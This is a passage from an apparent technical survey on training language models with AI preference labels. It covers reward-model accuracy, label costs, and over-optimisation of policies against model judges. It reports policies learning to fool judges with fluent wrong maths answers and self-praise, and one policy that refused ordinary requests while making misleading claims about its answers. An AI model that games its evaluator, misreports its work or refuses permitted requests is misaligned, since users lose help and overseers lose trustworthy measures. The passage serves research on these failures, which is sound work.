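Lee and colleagues came closer to changing only the labels. For each task, they took pairs of responses that people had already labelled, had PaLM 2 label them too, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. They then used each reward model to train a policy from the same starting model, which also served as the baseline. Three people ranked the responses to each prompt, without ties.

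The table shows how often people preferred the first policy in each comparison, before and after correcting for length. The correction matters because both trained policies wrote longer summaries, averaging 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, compared with 132 for the baseline.

| Comparison | Summaries | Corrected | Helpful dialogue | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
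| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| AI labels from a policy-sized judge against baseline | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Direct scoring against baseline | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |

More than half of the apparent gain on summaries came from length, whether the policy was trained on AI labels or human labels. The remaining gain was modest but similar for both kinds of label, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

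That doesn't prove the two kinds of label are equally good, because the tests could easily have missed a real difference of a few points in either direction. The researchers collected rankings for about 2,000 prompts across all their tests. If one comparison used 500 of them, its margin of error would be around four points either way. Results also shifted between rating sessions. The human-label policy beat the baseline 73% of the time in one session and 74% in another, but after correction for length the figures were 61% and 67%.

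For harmlessness, the raters marked each response as harmless or harmful on its own, because many pairs were equally safe. The policy trained on AI labels was harmless 88% of the time, the one trained on human labels 76%, and the baseline 64%. Correcting for length widened the lead slightly, to 91% against 78%. The human labels were Anthropic's older ones, which had rewarded evasion. That can't explain why they did worse, because an evasive answer counts as harmless here. A weakness of the test is that a policy that refused every request would score close to 100%, and Lee and colleagues didn't report how helpful these policies remained.

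Using a smaller judge hurt the policy surprisingly little. When the extra-small PaLM 2 supplied the labels, the policy still won 68% of comparisons with the baseline, and after the length correction it did exactly as well as the policy trained on the large model's labels. When the same extra-small judge scored responses directly, people preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those of the policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after correction. The researchers think that distilling the judge into a reward model loses some of its information, and that the reward model's staleness does further damage.

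On a fourth dataset, the Stanford Human Preferences collection, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after the researchers corrected for length. When they read the summaries, they also noticed that the human-label policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, when the AI-label policy did not. The AI-label policy wrote more run-on sentences. These may be only impressions, because a blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

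### A less accurate reward model and an equal policy

On summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels matched held-out human choices 74.2% of the time, while the one trained on human labels did so 79.3% of the time. The gap was wider for helpful dialogue (67.8% against 76.0%) and narrower for harmless dialogue (69.7% against 72.1%). A developer who relied on these figures would have picked human labels for all three tasks, but the resulting policies performed equally well on two tasks, and the policy trained with AI labels did better on the third.

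This is partly because the accuracy test favours the human-label reward model. The held-out choices come from the same dataset as its training labels, so the model scores higher for having learned those raters' habits as well as their sense of quality. The people who later judged the policies had no particular reason to share those habits.

The test also measures something different from what matters in training. It counts how often the reward model ranks a pair correctly, including close calls between responses that other models wrote. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's own responses, and training adjusts the policy to raise that score. A reward model that often misranks close calls can still improve the policy, provided its mistakes don't all favour the same feature.

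The experiment with the extra-small judge is the clearest evidence for this. A reward model trained on that judge's labels matched 66.4% of human choices, compared with 79.3% and 74.2% for the other two reward models. In order of decreasing reward model accuracy, the resulting policies beat the baseline on summaries 73%, 71% and 68% of the time, or 61%, 59% and 59% at equal length. Accuracy fell by 13 points, while the length-corrected win rate fell by about two points, which is within the variation between sessions.

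How the researchers chose the final policies may also have narrowed the gap. From each training run, they picked four versions with high rewards, had a language model compare each version's responses with the baseline's, and read a dozen examples themselves. A model's judgement therefore also helped select the human-label policy that the raters evaluated.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the proper way to test a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the result. This is expensive, so most developers will continue to check the reward model's accuracy first. Measuring accuracy can identify a useless reward model, but a five-point difference between two usable ones is a poor reason to choose one over the other.

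### Human disagreement as a ceiling

Human raters agreed with one another on 73% to 77% of the summary pairs, while the reward model trained on human labels scored 79.3% on choices from the same dataset. A judge can therefore score higher than the rate at which raters agree, although people often treat that rate as the maximum. Two ways in which raters could reach 75% agreement show how this is possible.

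In the first case, half the pairs have an obvious winner that everyone chooses, and the other half are toss-ups. Two raters agree on all of the first half and on half of the second, so they agree on 75% of pairs overall. A judge that always gives the majority's answer would also match a single rater 75% of the time, because it can only match the rater by chance on the toss-ups.

In the second, every pair has a better response, and each rater picks it 85.4% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which also happens 75% of the time (0.854² + 0.146²). But a judge that always picked the better response would match a single rater 85.4% of the time.

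If raters choose independently, any other pattern of disagreement puts the ceiling between 75% and 85%. A score of 79.3% suggests that the summary labels contain a fair amount of plain error, which a reward model can average out across many labels. The score also means that a judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is about as good as one more rater, and may still be noticeably worse than the best possible judge.

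The same confusion affects reported percentages of a "human ceiling". In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), interface design experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.724. A GPT-5.4 judge reached 0.48 and a GPT-5.5 judge 0.591, which the researchers describe as 67% and 82% of the human ceiling. But the 0.724 measures agreement between individual experts, while the 0.48 measures the judge's agreement with a majority vote. A majority vote is more stable than any one person's judgment, so the true ceiling is probably higher than 0.724.

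When the criterion leaves no room for opinion, human disagreement places almost no limit on how closely a model judge can match human labels. In *MKA* (2026), raters checked professional documents for specific values, required fields and formatting rules. The human raters agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.996, and the model judge's agreement with them reached 0.911. Preference labels usually record more subjective judgments. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that expert disagreement on subjective questions is part of what researchers should study, not only an error to remove. If so, a single label per pair loses information, whether a human or a model supplies it.

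### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of one summary label at 2023 prices. Their prompt averaged 830 tokens and the judge's reasoning 61. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written, and the judge saw each pair twice:

$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{0.06}{1000}\right) = \$0.057$$

The estimate for human labels is based on the price of Google Cloud's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words. A post with two summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label would cost about $0.67, nearly twelve times as much as a label from the model. Labelling all 92,000 summary pairs would have cost about $5,300 with the model and $62,000 with people. These figures leave out the cost of training raters and of setting up and testing the judge.

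Token prices change often, but the cost is easy to recalculate. The two passes use 1,660 input tokens and 122 output tokens. A model that charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, for example, would produce the label for $0.007, about a hundredth of what a human label cost in 2023. If the same model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning in each pass, the label would cost $0.065, slightly more than an AI label cost in 2023. The cost of a label from a modern judge depends mostly on how much reasoning the judge writes.

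The cost of human labels varies even more. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, experts from the relevant occupation took more than an hour on average to grade each comparison. At $60 an hour, one label would cost at least $60, or about a thousand times the cost of Lee and colleagues' AI label. AI labels save the most money on expert tasks, where the judge's mistakes are also hardest for a developer to notice.

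### Labels or demonstrations

A model that can judge which of two answers is better can usually also write a good one. A developer could therefore fine-tune the policy on the model's answers instead of using its judgements. Sharma and colleagues asked whether the gains credited to AI labels arose because the judge was a stronger model than the one that wrote the demonstrations.

Popular open recipes at the time fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preference labels from GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this approach with several families of open models, using a tenth of the prompts for demonstrations and the rest for labels and DPO. Training on the labels raised most models' win rates considerably, in some cases by more than ten points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts, with no preference labels, worked as well or better for every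 model. Adding GPT-4's labels after fine-tuning on its answers made little or no further difference. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

They offer an explanation based on a toy problem with 100 possible responses. The teacher's responses rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. A judge that always picks the better response labels 500,000 pairs of the student's responses. The student improves, but less than if it had been trained to copy 500,000 of the teacher's responses, because it hardly ever writes an excellent response and so the labeled pairs contain almost none to reinforce. A much weaker KL penalty would in theory let the student move further from its starting point, but it would then also exploit errors in the reward model.

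This is a serious objection to many results from 2023, but it is limited by the fact that GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, supplied the labels and judged the trained models. Sharma and colleagues expected this to favour the policy trained on GPT-4's labels, which makes their result more surprising. Li and colleagues' later work on preference leakage suggests the opposite, because it found that a judge's bias towards its students was much stronger after training on its text than after training on its labels. Some of the advantage of imitation may therefore have come from GPT-4's bias towards its own style, and the study had no human evaluation to test this.

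Lee and colleagues' experiments give a partial answer. In the direct-scoring run on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so there was no stronger model to imitate, and people still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. On summarization, people preferred the summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to the human-written reference summaries 79% of the time, so the policy had improved on the demonstrations in its dataset. The researchers didn't test whether copying the large PaLM 2's summaries would have done as well.

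The objection also doesn't affect the comparison between human and AI labels, because both of Lee and colleagues' policies started from the same demonstrations. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback, because people find it easier to compare two detailed answers than to write one, whereas a model may need more computation to compare two answers than to write one, since it has to read both. They advise using the best available demonstrations first and then measuring what the labels add. A company training the strongest model in existence has no better source of demonstrations, and labels on the model's own responses remain useful.

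### Current models and expert tasks

Lee and colleagues' models date from 2023, and most later research compares labels or reward models rather than trained policies. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes this gap in earlier work on splitting the labeling of comparisons between people and models. That work tested reward models and selecting the best of several responses, but not DPO or reinforcement learning.

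Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, had Gemini 3 Flash relabel 155,577 pairs on which users of the Arena website had voted. They tested the resulting reward models on expert prompts and on science, mathematics and programming. Reward models trained on a mixture of human and AI labels, with a learned weight for each example, did better than those trained on either source alone. The researchers tested only reward models, and Lee and colleagues' results show that such tests can be a weak predictor of how well a policy performs.

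*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained policies on labels from a probe that reads a model's internal activations, rather than from a judge answering a prompt. Human raters compared these policies with policies trained on 50,000 original labels from Anthropic's dataset. With DPO, the policies trained on the probe's labels were worse than those trained on the original labels but clearly better than those trained on random labels. With IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between two responses instead of an ever larger one, raters preferred the policy trained on the probe's labels. The test had only four raters and 250 pairs spread over six comparisons, but it suggests that which labels look better can depend on the training method.

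There is more evidence on the labels themselves. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a test in *AltRA-Test* of whether a model can replace one member of a human panel. They take three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's, and measure how the panel's agreement changes on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model passes if the evidence shows that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. Of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 71 passed with a standard prompt and 95 passed with each judge's best prompt.

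On MultiPref, one of the 20 datasets, people chose between chat responses. Their agreement was only 0.28, which would mean agreeing on 64% of pairs if the two answers were equally common. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33, while replacing one with either of two GPT-5.6 models lowered it to 0.24. Gemini apparently captured what the raters had in common better than a typical rater did. On a dataset about persuasion, people agreed slightly more (0.31), but no judge passed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered agreement to 0.06. A judge that does well on chat responses may therefore do badly on persuasion.

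A pass also means little when human agreement is low. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Human agreement was 0.04 on preferences between generated videos and 0.01 on preferences between generated speech samples. Replacing people with a model would do no measurable harm in these cases, but only because the human labels contain so little shared information. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

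On tasks that need some expertise, AI judges often come fairly close to the rate at which humans agree with each other. OpenAI trained an automated grader for *GDPval* that agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, while experts agreed with each other on 71%. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), the combined verdict of several models matched the majority of three experts in about 78% of cases drawn from specialist communities. Small models can also be adequate judges. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) found that GPT-5 nano agreed with volunteers on 62% to 78% of engineering answers, while the volunteers agreed with each other on 69.3%. However, the volunteers were not required to have expertise, so these figures show only that the judge resembled non-experts.

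Long answers with citations are harder to judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that AI judges and people reacted to them in substantially different ways, and that the judges sometimes responded to superficial features such as the year of a cited work. One cause is that a person can look up a source, while an AI judge often sees only the answer. The paper recommends giving the judge tools to open the cited documents.

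The comparison also depends on which people supply the human labels. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), clinically trained experts and ordinary raters scored the same emotional support responses. Two model judges agreed with the experts' average scores at a kappa of 0.63 to 0.72, compared with 0.41 to 0.53 for the ordinary raters. The experts scored only 60 responses, but a developer in that field who replaced crowdworkers with a model might get labels closer to expert opinion. Lee and colleagues advise that in medicine, law and employment, human experts who follow strict policies should remain the standard. Crowd labels can also be wrong by that standard, so a developer should test both crowd and model labels before paying for either.

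## How training magnifies the judge's errors

A judge can agree closely with experts on existing responses and still be a poor guide for training. Training moves the policy towards the responses that score highest, and some of these score highly only because the judge overrates them. If training goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while real quality stalls or falls, a failure known as over-optimisation or reward hacking. The judge may be overrating a feature already known to bias it, such as length or a confident tone, or one that nobody had noticed before training began.

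### From a small bonus to a habit

The strength of the KL penalty, β, determines how far an error in the score can shift the policy. For one prompt, training tries to maximise the average reward minus the penalty, where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model and *y* ranges over the possible responses:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The best policy described earlier, π*, gives each response the probability π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*, where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why it is the best, solve this for *r*(*y*) and substitute the result above, which turns the objective into

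$$\beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. So π* is the best policy.

If the judge gives one kind of response an undeserved bonus *b*, its odds against any response without the bonus grow by a factor of exp(*b*/β). With a bonus of 0.5, the factor is 1.65 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.1. If two responses are equally good and were equally common before training, the favoured one ends up with 62% and over 99% respectively, the same shares as the Ramaphosa answer.

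A judge with only a modest bias can produce a bonus of 0.5. If the judge chooses the favoured response in 62% of equally good pairs, the reward model learns a gap of that size. With β = 1 the policy ends up with the same preference as the judge, and a smaller β makes that preference stronger.

Rare habits can spread in the same way. If 1% of the reference model's responses contain a stock phrase that earns this bonus, and those responses are otherwise as good as the rest, training raises the share of such responses to 1.6% with β = 1 and to 60% with β = 0.1.

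A small β magnifies deserved rewards too, so it does the most harm when the judge's error is larger than the real difference in quality. If the judge's error favours one response by 0.5 but the other is really better by 0.3, the favoured response still leads by 0.2. The worse response then gets a 55% share with β = 1 and an 88% share with β = 0.1.

These figures describe the end point of training, which real runs may not reach. Some developers also use no penalty. The best policy then produces only the highest-scoring response, and how close the model gets to that policy is limited mainly by the amount of training.

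### Choosing the best of N responses

A developer can also optimise against a judge without training anything, by sampling *N* responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out what an imperfect judge costs in the simplest case. They assume that the judge's score *P* and the true quality *G* follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Quality then splits into a part that the score predicts and a part that it doesn't:

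$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

*Z* is independent of the scores. Because the developer chooses by score alone, *Z* averages zero in the chosen response, and the expected quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(P_1,\dots,P_N)\big]$$

A perfect judge has ρ = 1, so an imperfect judge gains ρ times as much as a perfect one. The highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect judge gains 1.77 by choosing from 16 responses, while a judge with ρ = 0.5 gains 0.88. The weaker judge would need about 31 responses to match the 1.03 that a perfect judge gains from four.

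This is wasteful, but it doesn't lower expected quality. A response with score *p* has expected quality ρ*p*, so a higher score predicts a better response as long as ρ is positive. A real decline in quality must therefore have another cause.

### Why quality can fall

Quality falls when some of the highest-scoring responses are bad, the policy can produce them, and the pressure to raise the score is strong enough to favour them. Suppose 90% of the reference model's responses are ordinary, with a score and true quality of 0. Another 9.9% are good, with a score and true quality of 1. The remaining 0.1% contain a trick that earns a score of 2, but their true quality is −1. The formula for π* gives these results.

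| β | Ordinary | Good | Trick | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 76.5% | 22.9% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 53.4% | 43.4% | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 9.7% | 58.2% | 32.1% | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 2.00 | −0.99 |

At first the policy improves, because good responses are far more common than tricks that fool the judge. As the penalty for departing from the reference model weakens, the tricks' higher scores outweigh their rarity. A developer who tested the judge on 1,000 responses from the reference model would find about one trick, and the judge would seem to agree with people almost perfectly.

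Reddy M and Karmakar found the same rise and fall in a set of small programming puzzles, where running a program shows how good it is. A simple learned scorer chose better programs as *N* grew to about 512, then worse ones. At *N* = 2,048, the programs it chose had a true score of 0.10, compared with 0.83 for programs chosen by running them. But in a larger set of puzzles, the weak scorer's results levelled off without a significant decline, and a stronger scorer's results were still improving at *N* = 4,096.

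A judge can overrate responses even from a model that wasn't trained to deceive it. The same researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 32 programs for each of a set of short Python tasks and then score them without running them. Among the tasks where the programs differed in quality, 13% had a program that scored 0.8 or more from the judge but 0.2 or less on the tests.

### Measurements of the decline

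The classic measurement is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough labels from people would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked how the large model scored the policies' responses, which they called the gold score.

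The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the small model's score kept climbing. Taking *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$\text{best of } N:\; d\,(A - Bd) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\; d\,(A - B\log d)$$

*A* and *B* are constants fitted to each reward model, and *B* measures how quickly errors reduce the gain. The researchers chose the first formula from data up to *N* = 1,000, then checked that it held for *N* up to 60,000. By these formulas, the gain from best-of-*N* selection peaks at half the distance at which it falls back to zero, and the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 37% of the distance at which it does. Larger reward models and more labels raised the gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels learned almost nothing. Larger policies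 gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more.

The labels in this experiment contained no errors, because the large model's judgments were correct by definition. The decline came entirely from the small models copying those judgments imperfectly. Real AI labels add a second source of error, the difference between the judge's preferences and people's, which this experiment can't measure.

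DPO has the same problem, even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for length changed the balance between win rate and distance but didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse.

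*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used known answers instead of the gold model. Wang trained small Qwen 2.5 policies to solve school maths problems, with no KL penalty. A frozen judge, which couldn't see the correct answers, decided whether each solution was right. The table shows the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's results on 200 separate test problems, before training and after 150 steps.

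| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Known answers (control) | – | 33% → 32% |

This policy didn't measurably improve even in the control, where the reward came from the known answers. Its lack of progress therefore can't be attributed to the judges, but the large falls can. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved by 5.4 points with known answers but showed no detectable improvement with any of the judges.

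The wrong answers the judges accepted were mostly fluent. The Qwen 7B judge accepted one in which every step was correct except the final addition, which gave 31 instead of 41.

### What over-optimised policies write

Bai and colleagues saw over-optimisation in the first experiment with AI harmlessness labels. When they trained their assistants for too long, some became overly harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts. Others answered most such prompts with the same reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". A kind closing line may well make one response better than another, but a judge comparing one pair at a time can't detect that the policy adds the same line to most of these responses. The researchers gave examples but didn't count how often this happened.

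In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B to predict the next line in everyday conversations, with a second copy of the model as the judge. The judge compared each reply with what the person had really said and scored it out of 2, with up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including the same information. Its scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 for a policy that answered directly and 1.8 for one that reasoned first.

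Meanwhile, the policies became worse at predicting human replies. The average log-probability they gave to real replies was −3.56 before training. It fell to −4.4 for the policy that answered directly and to −10.2 for the one that reasoned first. In a blind test on 100 conversations, two people compared each model's replies with the real ones. The untrained model won 36.5% of its comparisons, and neither judge-trained policy won any. Models trained directly on the human replies won almost half.

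The judge-trained policies had learned to write long, repetitive and excessively polite replies. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the policies learned other ways to raise their scores. The judge was given the real human reply every time, so a reference doesn't ensure that a judge will detect when a response has drifted away from it.

A policy can also learn to praise its own work. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model to predict what a computer would display after an action, such as the output of a terminal command. A judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and realism. The model began adding statements that the operation had succeeded and echoing words from the judge's instructions, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. The team doesn't report how often this happened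 or how much it raised the scores.

The clearest collapse in accuracy came when a model judged itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Base solved school maths problems and then answered the question "Is the answer correct?" about each solution. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained on the known answers. But when training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer must be right and repeated statements of the final result.

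In this case the judge was useful for a long time before it became harmful. A developer who looked only at the first part of the run would have concluded that self-evaluation worked as well as known answers.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

A stronger KL penalty needs no extra labels, but it limits real improvement as well as the effect of the judge's errors. In the example with the trick, β = 0.5 limits tricks to 3.2% of responses, but more than half of the responses are still ordinary. The best β depends on how common the overrated responses are and how much the judge overrates them, and developers seldom know either.

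Experiments suggest that the penalty does little more than stopping training earlier would. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. Liu, Yu and colleagues also found that a penalty did not prevent over-optimisation against their non-reasoning judges.

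Stopping training early saves computation. Rentschler and Roberts note that it avoids the collapse but leaves the judge as easy to exploit as before. The developer also needs a measure of quality other than the judge's score to know when to stop. Rentschler and Roberts could have used accuracy on problems with known answers. For open-ended writing, people usually have to provide the measure.

A second model judge may not be a safe substitute. Liu, Yu and colleagues used reasoning judges to train policies that became deceptive. The policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b, the study's gold standard, rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the policies had learned to mislead it. One policy refused ordinary requests and surrounded the refusals with misleading claims about the task and the quality of its answer. It still beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of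 the time on a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. A developer using either judge to decide when to stop would have kept training.

### Using a stronger judge

Better judges reduce the damage. In Wang's 12 combinations of policy and judge, the judges that best separated right answers from wrong ones at the start accepted fewer wrong answers late in training (a rank correlation of −0.69). But even the best judge, Qwen 7B, got much worse. At a threshold that passed 80% of correct answers, it accepted 16% of the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers at first and 47% late in training.

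Wang planned two comparisons to test some researchers' argument that the important factor is how much more capable the judge is than the policy. In both, the judge with the larger advantage was fooled sooner, but the experiment had only 12 combinations, too few to formally separate the two explanations. Size is also an unreliable guide, because judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families differed widely in how badly the policy fooled them. Testing a candidate judge on the policy's own correct and incorrect responses is more informative.

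Liu, Yu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with judges that didn't reason. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but every policy had over-optimised by the end of training. This included the policy trained with their 14-billion-parameter judge, even though that judge agreed strongly with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

A stronger judge takes a lot of computing power if it scores every response during training. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 A100 graphics processors to train a policy and set aside another 32 for the reasoning judge. The longest runs took about 120 hours, so judging alone took up roughly 3,840 processor-hours. Comparing pairs instead of scoring single responses made training about six times slower.

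Cheaper improvements to the judge have a worse record:

- **Rewriting the prompt.** *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimiser that raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating phrasing that the judge rewarded. The researchers tried to improve a judge of code quality by refining its prompt over six rounds, using 54 code repositories that experts had labelled, and this failed too. The tuning had fitted the ten cases they used for it instead of human judgement in general.
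- **Recalibrating the scores.** Converting a judge's scores to more realistic ones can't change which response it ranks first, as long as the order stays the same. Reddy M and Karmakar reduced the average error of a judge's scores by 30% in this way. But the judge had been underrating programs in general, so the correction raised its scores and made the most overrated programs look even better.
- **Showing the judge its past mistakes.** In the same experiments, adding a record of earlier errors to the prompt made the judge's scores less accurate.
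- **Averaging several judges.** Rentschler and Roberts combined the policy's own verdict with those of three other models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, because the policy found solutions that most of the judges wrongly accepted.

### Refreshing the reward model

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses keeps it from going stale and also helps limit over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation but helps less each time. New labels correct the errors that the policy has already started to exploit, but the policy can then exploit others.

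Reddy M and Karmakar tested how much the source of the new labels matters. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 400 steps on short Python tasks, using a deliberately simple reward model. In two of the four runs, they refitted the reward model every 25 steps on a tenth of the policy's recent programs. They ran the programs to get the test scores, which have a maximum of 1.

| Source of the reward | Final score from the reward | Best test score | Final test score |
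|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 0.615 | 0.617 | 0.063 |
| Refitted on a model judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.635 | 0.288 |
| Refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.665 | 0.397 |
| Test results for every program | 0.460 | 0.687 | 0.460 |

With the fixed reward model, the policy ended up writing fragments of about 17 tokens that scored well but rarely worked. Refitting the reward model on a judge's labels prevented much of this, although those labels differed from the test results by 0.32 on average. Refitting it on test results worked better and required running only about a tenth as many programs as testing every program.

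The researchers ran each version only once, so the gap between 0.288 and 0.397 is uncertain. Even the policy rewarded by real tests finished well below its best score, so reward errors can't explain the whole decline in the other runs. The fairest comparison for those runs is with that policy's final score of 0.460.

### Anchoring with known answers

Rentschler and Roberts found a less demanding way to prevent the collapse in their self-judging model. On some prompts, they showed the judge the correct answer before asking whether the solution was right. Accuracy stayed stable through the long training run when they did this on 10% of prompts, and declined only slightly when they did it on 1%.

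The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to a solution being correct, which may help explain why so few known answers were enough. Suppose that, on a prompt without a known answer, the judge gives an honest solution a probability of 0.80 and a bluff 0.99. The bluff's reward is then 0.21 higher. If the judge can see the correct answer, it might give the honest solution 0.99 and the bluff 0.0001, which makes the bluff's reward 9.2 lower. With these invented numbers, bluffing gets a lower average reward than honesty once more than about 2.3% of prompts have known answers. A reward limited to values between 0 and 1 would penalize the bluff much less, so a developer using one might need more known answers.

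The Qwen team combined their judge's ratings with automatic checks in a ratio of nine to one. They also had the judge require an exact match for any output with only one correct form, so adding praise there earned no reward. They gave the judge only the model's prediction, without its reasoning. They credit the checks with reducing the exploitation but don't report how much each measure contributed.

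Automatic checks also make mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), another survey, notes that rule-based maths checkers can reject a correct answer in an unfamiliar format. Policies can also exploit gaps in software tests, and a single reference answer may cover only part of what makes a response good.

The larger limitation is that many preference labels concern qualities such as tact or clarity, which have no correct answer. A developer can mix in maths and programming tasks that do have one, but the policy may learn to be accurate on those tasks and stay excessively polite everywhere else. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, the prompts with and without known answers were the same kind of maths problem, so a bluff that worked on prompts without known answers failed on prompts with them. Their result doesn't show that including maths problems with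 known answers would keep a policy from exploiting a judge of conversation.

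## Repeated rounds in which a model judges its own responses

A few known answers were enough to stop Rentschler and Roberts's self-judging model from collapsing, but most conversations have no known answers. Self-rewarding training relies instead on the hope that when the same model writes and judges, training that improves its writing will also improve its judging, giving the next round better labels. The labels can also get worse, because a model trained on its own mistaken verdicts may become more confident in them.

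### The original loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They argued that human labels may limit a model to human-level quality, and that a frozen reward model can't improve while the policy trains. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. An earlier version of the model produced the judging examples by evaluating responses that people had already ranked, and they kept only the evaluations whose scores matched the human ranking.

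The resulting model, M1, then went through the first round:

1. A separate chat model wrote new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. M1 wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. M1 scored each response from 0 to 5 on a list of five criteria, with a short justification. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair, unless their scores were equal. DPO on these pairs produced M2.

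M1 supplied 3,964 pairs. M2 then repeated the process and supplied 6,942 pairs to train M3, where the experiment ended.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

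In direct comparisons, M2 beat M1 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 47.7% of the time and lost 12.5%. The rest were ties. The researchers themselves also compared responses to 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written each response, and the later models again did better.

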